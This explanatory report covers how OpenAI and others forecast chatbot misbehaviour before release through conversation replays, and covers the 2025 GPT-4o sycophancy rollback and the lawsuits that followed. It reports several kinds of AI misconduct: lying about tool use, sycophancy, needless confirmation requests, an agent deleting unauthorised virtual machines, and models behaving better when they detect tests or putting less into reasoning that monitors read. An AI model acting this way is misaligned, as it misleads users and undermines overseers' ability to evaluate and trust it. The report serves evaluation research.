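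*The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients' answers to a questionnaire with those of real people in a large American health survey. Depending on the model, 59 to 77 per cent of the simulated patients reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.2 per cent of the real respondents. Part of the difference may arise because psychiatric patients are more likely to have such thoughts than the general public. Even so, anyone who used the simulated answers to estimate how common suicidal thoughts are among a chatbot's users would be badly wrong.

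Real data corrected much of the error introduced by simulated patients. The researchers trained statistical models on the simulated answers and tested their predictions on real people. With GPT-4o's simulated patients, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.129. An adjustment based on other real respondents reduced it to 0.100, close to the 0.096 of a model trained on real answers. The adjustment required answers from real people, but they only had to fill in a questionnaire, which is much safer than testing a chatbot during a crisis.

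Simulated crises are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur. If a simulated patient writes something a desperate person could plausibly write and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the developer has found a real fault, even if the patient is unrepresentative. A thousand safe answers are weaker evidence that the chatbot is safe, because the simulated patients may all have stated their distress openly, while a real person might mention only that they have stopped sleeping and are giving away their dog.

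## Can past conversations predict how a new model will behave in use?

A developer's log of real conversations may include a message to an earlier model from someone who has stopped sleeping and is giving away their dog. The developer can then send that message to a new model and read the answer, instead of inventing a test case. Deployment simulation does this on a large scale by replaying the openings of past conversations to an unreleased model and examining its next answers. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published the most detailed test of the method in June 2026.

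### How a replay works

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT how many panels she needs for a garden fence, gets an answer, and then asks what 17 panels would cost at £38.50 each. The conversation continues for another six messages. A replay has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations. If it picks the question about cost, it keeps everything up to and including that message and discards the rest.
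2. The new model writes the next answer in a copy of ChatGPT's usual environment, including its tools.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model checks every answer for each listed kind of misbehaviour, under instructions that OpenAI then leaves unchanged. The share of answers it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecast.

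To forecast how often a new model will misbehave in a particular way, the researchers have it answer openings from conversations with an older model and measure the rate of that misbehaviour. They compare this forecast with the realised rate, which is how often the new model misbehaves in that way after release. The error is the larger rate divided by the smaller. For hateful content, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1 cases per 100,000 answers and the realised rate was 39.0, so the error was about 1.6. A forecast of about 61 would have been too high by the same factor. The researchers add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

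### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involved harmful content and most of the rest involved dishonesty. The table shows seven of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, along with the error from assuming that nothing would change after GPT-5.2.

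| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
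| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Using a browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

The method's most useful success was its forecast of how often the new model would lie about tools, which includes inventing a tool's results. The rate more than tripled, and the replay predicted it almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

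Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover nine kinds of harmful content. Over the three changes of model, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of harmful content in actual use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests did so in 7.

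Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. All four models had perfect scores on those prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremist content narrows replay's lead, with 9 of 10 predictions correct for replay and 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts. But the tied scores still show a weakness of such tests, because the actual rate of extremist content changed each time.

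### The prediction that failed

The researchers' main preregistered hypothesis was that replay would predict better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. The results did not support it. They scored each forecast *p* by −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*, where *K* is the number of cases found in *N* answers. A lower score is better because it means the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse.

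Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 cases where the realised rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern helps explain replay's failure, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. A few common faults also strongly affected the average. Excluding fabricated facts would have put replay ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

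The evidence from forecasts made entirely before GPT-5.4's release is weaker than the 92 per cent suggests. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Replay's advantage over the difficult prompts was not statistically significant with the original forecasts (*p* = 0.13), but it was with the revised ones (*p* = 0.006). After the team corrected errors it found later, the result was borderline (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues report all three figures and say that the last one does not count as confirmation.

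### Why the largest error happened

OpenAI uses the term "calculator hacking" for when a model does a sum with its browser tool but behaves as though it had run a search. Asked about the fence panels, the model might multiply 17 by £38.50 in the browser and then imply that it had looked up the answer. The total of £654.50 would be right, but the woman would be misled about where it came from.

This fault first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated audit detected it when the researchers later simulated that release, so OpenAI could have caught it by running a replay at the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay predicted a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2.

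To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own conversations. The ratio between the realised rate and the forecast can then be split in two:

*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2) = [*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2)]

The ratio *r*(5.4)/*r*(5.4 → 5.4) compares real use with a replay of the same model on its own conversations, so a value other than 1 points to an imperfect copy of ChatGPT's environment. The ratio *r*(5.4 → 5.4)/*r*(5.4 → 5.2) keeps the model and the copy the same and changes only the openings. The two errors can partly cancel. For example, if the forecast were 12, the replay on GPT-5.4's own openings 20 and the realised rate 15, the forecast would be off by a factor of only 1.25, despite errors of 1.33 from the environment and 1.67 from the openings.

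The largest errors came mainly from flaws in the copy. With a perfect copy, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in the openings can therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator miss, which leaves a factor of roughly 8 for the copy. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because they generated the replayed answers with different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

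### How quickly use changes

The openings from GPT-5.2 came from 11 December to 31 January, and those from GPT-5.4 came from 12 to 26 March. Changes in the conversations over that period changed none of the 20 rates by more than a factor of about 2.5. Conversations a few months old can therefore be a reasonable guide to how the next version of the same chatbot will behave, although an unexpected 2.5-fold rise in unsafe answers about self-harm would still matter. Users may also have changed what they asked in ways that had little effect on these rates, such as switching from recipes to tax returns.

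Williams and colleagues now think it might have been better to use only the most recent conversations, because the rates also vary while a single model is in service. A longer period covers more seasonal variation, but conversations from the latest weeks are probably closer to those the new model will receive.

This evidence doesn't show that old conversations can predict how people will use a new kind of product. If ChatGPT gained the ability to pay household bills, the log would contain few requests to do so, because people who knew it couldn't pay them had no reason to ask. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A completely new service has no log to replay. For example, before Google took its eye-scanning system to the Thai clinics, it had no record of how the system handled photographs taken there in poor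 light.

### Tests that look like tests

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that such awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. A developer could then release a model that had behaved well partly because it detected the test.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to create a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled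 involved users trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

A replayed opening has few such clues because a real person wrote it for their own reasons. The message about fence panels is exactly what the woman typed, including any spelling mistakes.

The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about oversight, such as how someone might grade or monitor it. They found these in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, 0.08 per cent of replays, and 62 to 76 per cent of tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating.

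Newer models may be more likely to notice that a replayed conversation is a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 programming tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original work. Other models had done the original work, so Astra may just mention tests more often in any setting. Comparing the replays with Astra's own real work would show whether it does.

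Astra's replays had 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol's had 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognised the test, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Replaying an agent's work

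Replaying a chat mostly requires its text, but replaying an agent's work also requires outside files and services, which are hard to recreate and risky to use live. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could see the record of the original task, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past replies from the same tools, and read, but not change, some online services. The record also let it reproduce temporary faults, such as a dropped connection.

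As a test of the simulation's realism, a judge model compared the real and simulated versions of each task's final stage and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge chose the simulation only 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. In the later test with Astra, the rate was 42.6 per cent, perhaps because the judge was a newer model.

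OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that one replay of this kind predicted more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of the company's own use then showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those, which may have erased some unsaved work.

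These tasks suit the method unusually well because OpenAI could restore the code to its earlier state. In a replay of the laptop case, the simulated tools might not reflect that the folder is shared. The agent could then delete the photographs, and the test would show no harm to the user's sister.

### What a replay leaves out

The study of ChatGPT excluded people who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, Codex, products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. If the father had uploaded a photograph of the paracetamol label instead of typing his question, his conversation would not have been in the sample. The forecasts may be less accurate for these kinds of use, some of which involve sensitive or high-stakes matters.

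A replay also stops after one answer. The woman with the fence never saw the new model's reply, so nobody knows whether she would have questioned it, corrected it or bought the wrong number of panels. In longer conversations, the opening includes the old model's earlier answers, which the new model might not have given. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But those forecasts concerned misbehaviour in a single answer, and some harm builds up over many answers, as when a chatbot gradually encourages a lonely user to depend on it.

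Even an accurate forecast predicts only what the grader will flag. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can exactly match the rate measured after release, but both will be half the true rate. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of dishonesty. OpenAI defines a fabricated fact as one that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so flagged dishonesty could fall partly because the grader has less evidence.

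Finding an unlisted fault is harder than counting a known one. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. A fault that occurred in 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that the audit would notice any fault with at least ten examples. Their only evidence for this is calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

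OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. To test a different monitor, the one it used for its own coding agents, OpenAI removed the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but it rated fewer than half of them severe enough that they would normally be sent to a human reviewer.

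Very rare disasters will usually be missing from any sample of practical size. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest including more high-risk conversations than a random sample would, then correcting for the excess. For example, if conversations about self-harm were 50 times as common in the sample as in real use, each fault found in them would count as a fiftieth of a case. This would help with rare faults in known kinds of conversation, but not with faults that depend on an ability no earlier model had.

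### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private log, but anyone can use WildChat, the donated conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of them. The average prediction error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

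Conversations that were two or three years old predicted a new model's behaviour surprisingly well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that about two-thirds of their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and that 3 per cent were only a greeting. Replaying these conversations still produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the models that originally answered them did not have this fault. Some faults seem to depend more on the model than on the details of what people ask.

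WildChat was much less useful for predicting faults involving tools and longer tasks, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. For six such categories, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme errors must have inflated that figure, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 across eight categories that include these six. Still, WildChat is mostly short chats and contains little of the work that people now give to agents.

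Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the grader didn't have it, the average error for those eight categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside group could therefore get a rough idea of many faults, but would have trouble telling whether a model had concealed uncertainty.

Public conversations also make it possible to compare models from companies that cannot share their logs. Sheahan and Carroll put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used an OpenAI model to look for misbehaviour in the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented conversations, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (a correlation of 0.97).

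The agreement is hard to interpret because Petri is meant to detect serious misconduct, such as deceiving users or resisting oversight, whereas most WildChat conversations are ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

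### Use since the study

OpenAI has kept using the method but has not always been able to check its forecasts. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, it called the process "still experimental" and said that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By GPT-5.6, the company had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what had happened, so it skipped the fifth step for that release.

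For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the old and new models instead of predicting exact rates. If the simulated environment doubles the rate of some fault for both models, the ratio between them is still right. From this comparison, the company expected about 30 per cent fewer false claims of completed work and 10 per cent less concealed uncertainty. This assumes that the simulation distorts both models' behaviour equally, which may not hold if one of them uses tools more. OpenAI also used a lenient statistical test, which would flag about one in ten unchanged rates as changed.

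No outside group appears to have repeated the main study, and only OpenAI has the private conversations needed to repeat it exactly. Other companies use related methods. *Screen Before You Serve*, a 2026 paper from the digital bank Nubank, describes testing customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty set-up. Nubank uses the simulations to screen out bad versions but still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

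## Is public release an acceptable way to find faults?

However realistic a replay is, users are the first people to act on a new model's answers. By the time their complaints lead the developer to a fault, some of them have already been exposed to it. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one such case, an update to GPT-4o that it released to ChatGPT users in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their own interests. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

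### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before releasing an update. Staff gave the model fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and tested its personality. Experienced colleagues talked to it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on malicious users, with some coverage of high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The most capable models also went through red-teaming and tests for catastrophic risks. Finally, a small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, and staff looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use.

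The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scored the model's answers with several reward signals. These measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

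An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. A man tells a chatbot that he will quit his job to sell candles. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval has a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.58. Suppose that three changes each move 0.1 of the weight from the main signal to approval. After two changes the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.66, but after the third it scores lower, by 0.65 to 0.70. A team that tested each change separately would have found no problem.

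Before release, the fixed tests looked fine, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. However, the A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it partly measured the same approval that training had just rewarded.

Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, its Model Spec discouraged it, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

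### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

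User feedback therefore helped to cause the fault and then helped to reveal it. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer just after reading it. A written complaint can explain what was wrong, such as ChatGPT praising a business idea, an example mentioned in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. People may also come to distrust compliments they enjoyed at first. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

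OpenAI also admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus. People were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. A flattering answer could do more harm to someone seeking such advice than to someone asking for a limerick. OpenAI could have looked for the change in use in its own logs, so it did not need a faulty release to discover it.

### What has changed at OpenAI

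After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes offer users an opt-in "alpha" trial. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Some of these changes are visible in later releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. The comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn, so the improvement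 went beyond reversing the fault in that version.

Even so, OpenAI measured another serious weakness only after GPT-5's release. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test built from more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health. The default model from August behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27 per cent of them, compared with 92 per cent for an October update. Because the conversations were chosen to be difficult, the 27 per cent figure does not describe ordinary use. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the same guidelines helped shape both the training and the test. In real conversations about these problems, OpenAI reported that poor answers fell by 65 per cent, a smaller reduction than in the test.

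The company then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. By May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) listed mental health tests with simulated users. These additions matter, but they do not guarantee a correct forecast. OpenAI's replay, for example, greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a few testers' doubts would now stop a release with good numbers.

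### What outside tests show

The outside evidence partly supports OpenAI's claim of improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that, in the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and disagreed with users more. But ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Results for GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface in October 2025 were the reverse of those from August. If results can change that much within two months, a single outside test is weak evidence of how a service will behave a few months later.

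Evidence of a wider improvement is weaker. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) collected answers from 102 models made by 17 companies and compared how many points each raised for and against what the user was already inclined to do. It found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models, and no significant trend in either direction on two other measures. About 73 per cent of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but that average does not show whether GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-4o.

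Progress can also reverse. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 2.0 score.

Removing thumbs-up ratings from training would not solve the problem either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of open models. Some kinds were already common in the base models, before any training on people's preferences. Emotional validation jumped when developers trained the models on example answers. Between the first stage and the last, the models became more likely to give up a correct answer under pressure from the user. This fits OpenAI's account that user ratings probably amplified a tendency the model already had.

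GPT-5 was therefore probably less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model, so the evidence cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new release process.

### The case for learning through release

OpenAI's main argument is that testing has limits. After the rollback, it wrote that "we can't predict every issue" and that "real-world use helps us spot problems". The first claim is true, as Google's trouble with the question about eating rocks showed.

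The GPT-4o update is a weak example of this argument, however. OpenAI knew about sycophancy, had a rule against it and employed testers who sensed something was wrong. It had no test for sycophancy, but it could have built one before the release. The argument justifies releasing a system that may have unknown faults, but it doesn't justify skipping a practical check for a known fault.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5's main model gave 44 per cent fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o did. Longer testing before release would have left people with the less accurate model for longer.

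Supporters of gradual release also argue that it limits the effects of faults. Whether it does depends on how gradual the release is and how the developer looks for faults. Suppose a service has 500 million daily users and its developer notices a fault only after 10,000 complaints. If users send one complaint for every 10,000 days of individual use, the developer will notice the fault after 100 million user-days, however many people have the update. Withdrawing the update then takes two more days.

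If everyone has the update, the complaints arrive in about five hours, and the withdrawal adds 1,000 million user-days of exposure. If only 5 million people have it, the complaints take 20 days, but the withdrawal adds only 10 million user-days. Total exposure falls tenfold, from 1,100 million user-days to 110 million, although the group is a hundred times smaller. The company could reduce exposure further by examining the first group's conversations closely instead of waiting for complaints. OpenAI's rollout in April 2025 took two days, which left little time to examine conversations or wait for complaints.

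A third argument is that institutions learn from use. Developers can turn a fault into a new test, as OpenAI did, and regulators and the public gain experience with a technology while it is still changing. OpenAI also published an account of its mistake that other companies could learn from. But the learning was slow. OpenAI named over-reliance as a concern in that account, but its tests for emotional reliance became standard six months after the rollback.

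### The case against

Users did not agree to be test subjects. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, so people could not have chosen to wait. Participants in the Oxford medical trial knew that they were in a study and only acting as patients. A company can reply that almost every software update is partly an experiment and that nobody would read a consent form for each one. That argument is reasonable for a new menu, but less convincing for a change in how a chatbot responds to someone who is thinking of leaving their family.

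People who never chose the product have an even stronger objection. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) describes pedestrians in Arizona who were angry that Waymo was testing self-driving cars around them without their consent, and that the cars had injured people. Some slashed tyres or threw rocks at the cars. Pedestrians cannot opt out of the traffic the way a ChatGPT user can close the app.

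Harm also falls unevenly across users. Most people could laugh at a flattering chatbot, but someone in a manic episode might take its encouragement seriously and empty a savings account. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, and the company warned that such rare events are hard to measure. Among 500 million users, those shares would amount to about 350,000 people in the first group and 750,000 in each of the others.

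Some of this harm is permanent, because rolling back to the old model does not recover lost savings. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot roll it back at all, since anyone can keep a copy. A participant in a US government workshop called such models "impossible to retract".

The hardest objection to verify is that the prospect of fixing faults later weakens testing before release. OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers in April 2025 is consistent with this objection, since a company that can reverse an update within days has less reason to delay it. But the promising A/B results could also explain the decision, and the company has since added tests. Competition also gives developers a reason to hurry, whether or not they expect to fix faults later.

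Public release is easiest to defend when users can recognise a fault and its effects are small and reversible, as with most absurd search answers. It is much harder to defend when users miss a fault because it flatters them, or when one mistake can ruin a life. Even in the first case, the developer should already have run the tests it could reasonably have thought of, and somebody should be ready to withdraw the system.

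### What the attorneys general allege

Several US states took these questions to court in 2026, starting with Florida in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of releasing AI carelessly and making misleading claims about safety, and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

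Seven private lawsuits from November 2025 similarly claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). If the plaintiffs can prove this, the argument for learning through release would not help OpenAI much, because the company would already have known about the fault.

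Later in June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. Harvey (2026) notes in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that the subpoena covers sycophancy as well as advertising, health data and the treatment of minors and older people. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would respond "constructively".

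Eight more states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. The states also claim that OpenAI designed it to be agreeable so that users would trust it (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

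The states will have to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. A low average is compatible with very heavy use by a few teenagers. If 99 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spends five hours, the average is only about 13 minutes.

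### Measures between testing and full release

Developers can learn from real use without giving an update to everyone at once. The table compares five ways to limit the risk.

| Measure | How it works | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in trial | volunteers use a version that they know is unfinished | irritating behaviour, faults that build up over days | people who do not volunteer, children |
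| Shadow running | the new model answers copies of current requests, but users see only the old model's answers | errors, slowness, changes in tone | users' reactions, the effects of actions |
| Staged rollout | a small share of users gets the update before everyone else | fairly common faults, users' reactions | rare faults and slow harm in the early stages |
| Stopping rule | the company decides in advance which results will halt the release | changes in whatever the company measures | everything else |
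| Rollback | the company restores the previous version | whether the fault disappears with the update | harm already done, copies of published weights |

An opt-in trial deals with the problem of consent, at least for the volunteers. It might have revealed GPT-4o's flattery if OpenAI had asked them for written comments after a week of use. But volunteers are likely to include many enthusiasts, and few people in a crisis sign up to test software.

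Shadow running resembles the replays that OpenAI now uses, except that it uses live requests. It exposes nobody to a bad answer. It could have detected the flattery before release if someone had told the graders to look for it. Like replays, it is less suitable for agents that act on real accounts and files.

A staged rollout shows how people react, but its first stage may be too small to reveal harm that affects a small share of users. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about seven users in a group of 10,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with about 3,500 in a group of 5 million.

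Detecting a change in how often a rare fault occurs also takes many answers. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 answers and an update doubles the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with an ordinary statistical test, a company needs about 23,500 answers from each version. If the original rate is 1 in 100,000, it needs about 2.4 million from each. Only a large service can collect that many quickly, and it also needs an automatic grader that recognises the fault.

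Some recent staged releases have aimed to limit misuse by dangerous people instead. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and it planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers before other users. These restrictions can reduce misuse, but a wider release would still expose the system to new conditions. A group of trusted partners probably includes few lonely teenagers or parents awake at 5 a.m. with a feverish child.

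A stopping rule makes it harder for a company to explain away bad news after it has announced a launch date, but the rule works only if its measure can detect the fault. If OpenAI had decided in April 2025 to stop whenever approval fell, it would have continued. A rule can also cause false alarms. If a company tests each day's data separately and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, it has about a 51 per cent chance of at least one in two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Requiring stronger evidence each day reduces that chance, but the company will then take longer to notice a real fault.

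Rollback works best when the company has kept the old version ready and decided who may order a return to it. OpenAI changed the system prompt to partly fix the problem sooner, while it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. The company later said that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than training does.

### Who has to look, and who has to act

These measures help only if someone collects the evidence and someone has the authority to respond to it. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with more than 250 participants in total. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, combines input from the workshops with a review of 87 papers. It describes problems and open questions but imposes no duties.

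Monitoring of users' experience was particularly weak. Participants wanted to know how people's behaviour changed as they used a system and who was using it, since a fault matters more if the users are children or doctors. They expected most users, except perhaps unhappy ones, to ignore pop-up surveys. Some also thought that incident monitoring relied too heavily on news coverage, which favours faults that can be shown in a screenshot.

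Workshop participants asked who should monitor systems, who should fix faults and how to reduce the burden on end users, but the workshops left these questions open. At the pharmacy, for example, the customer with the stammer knows what is wrong with the voice assistant, but she may have no way to tell the company that could retrain the model.

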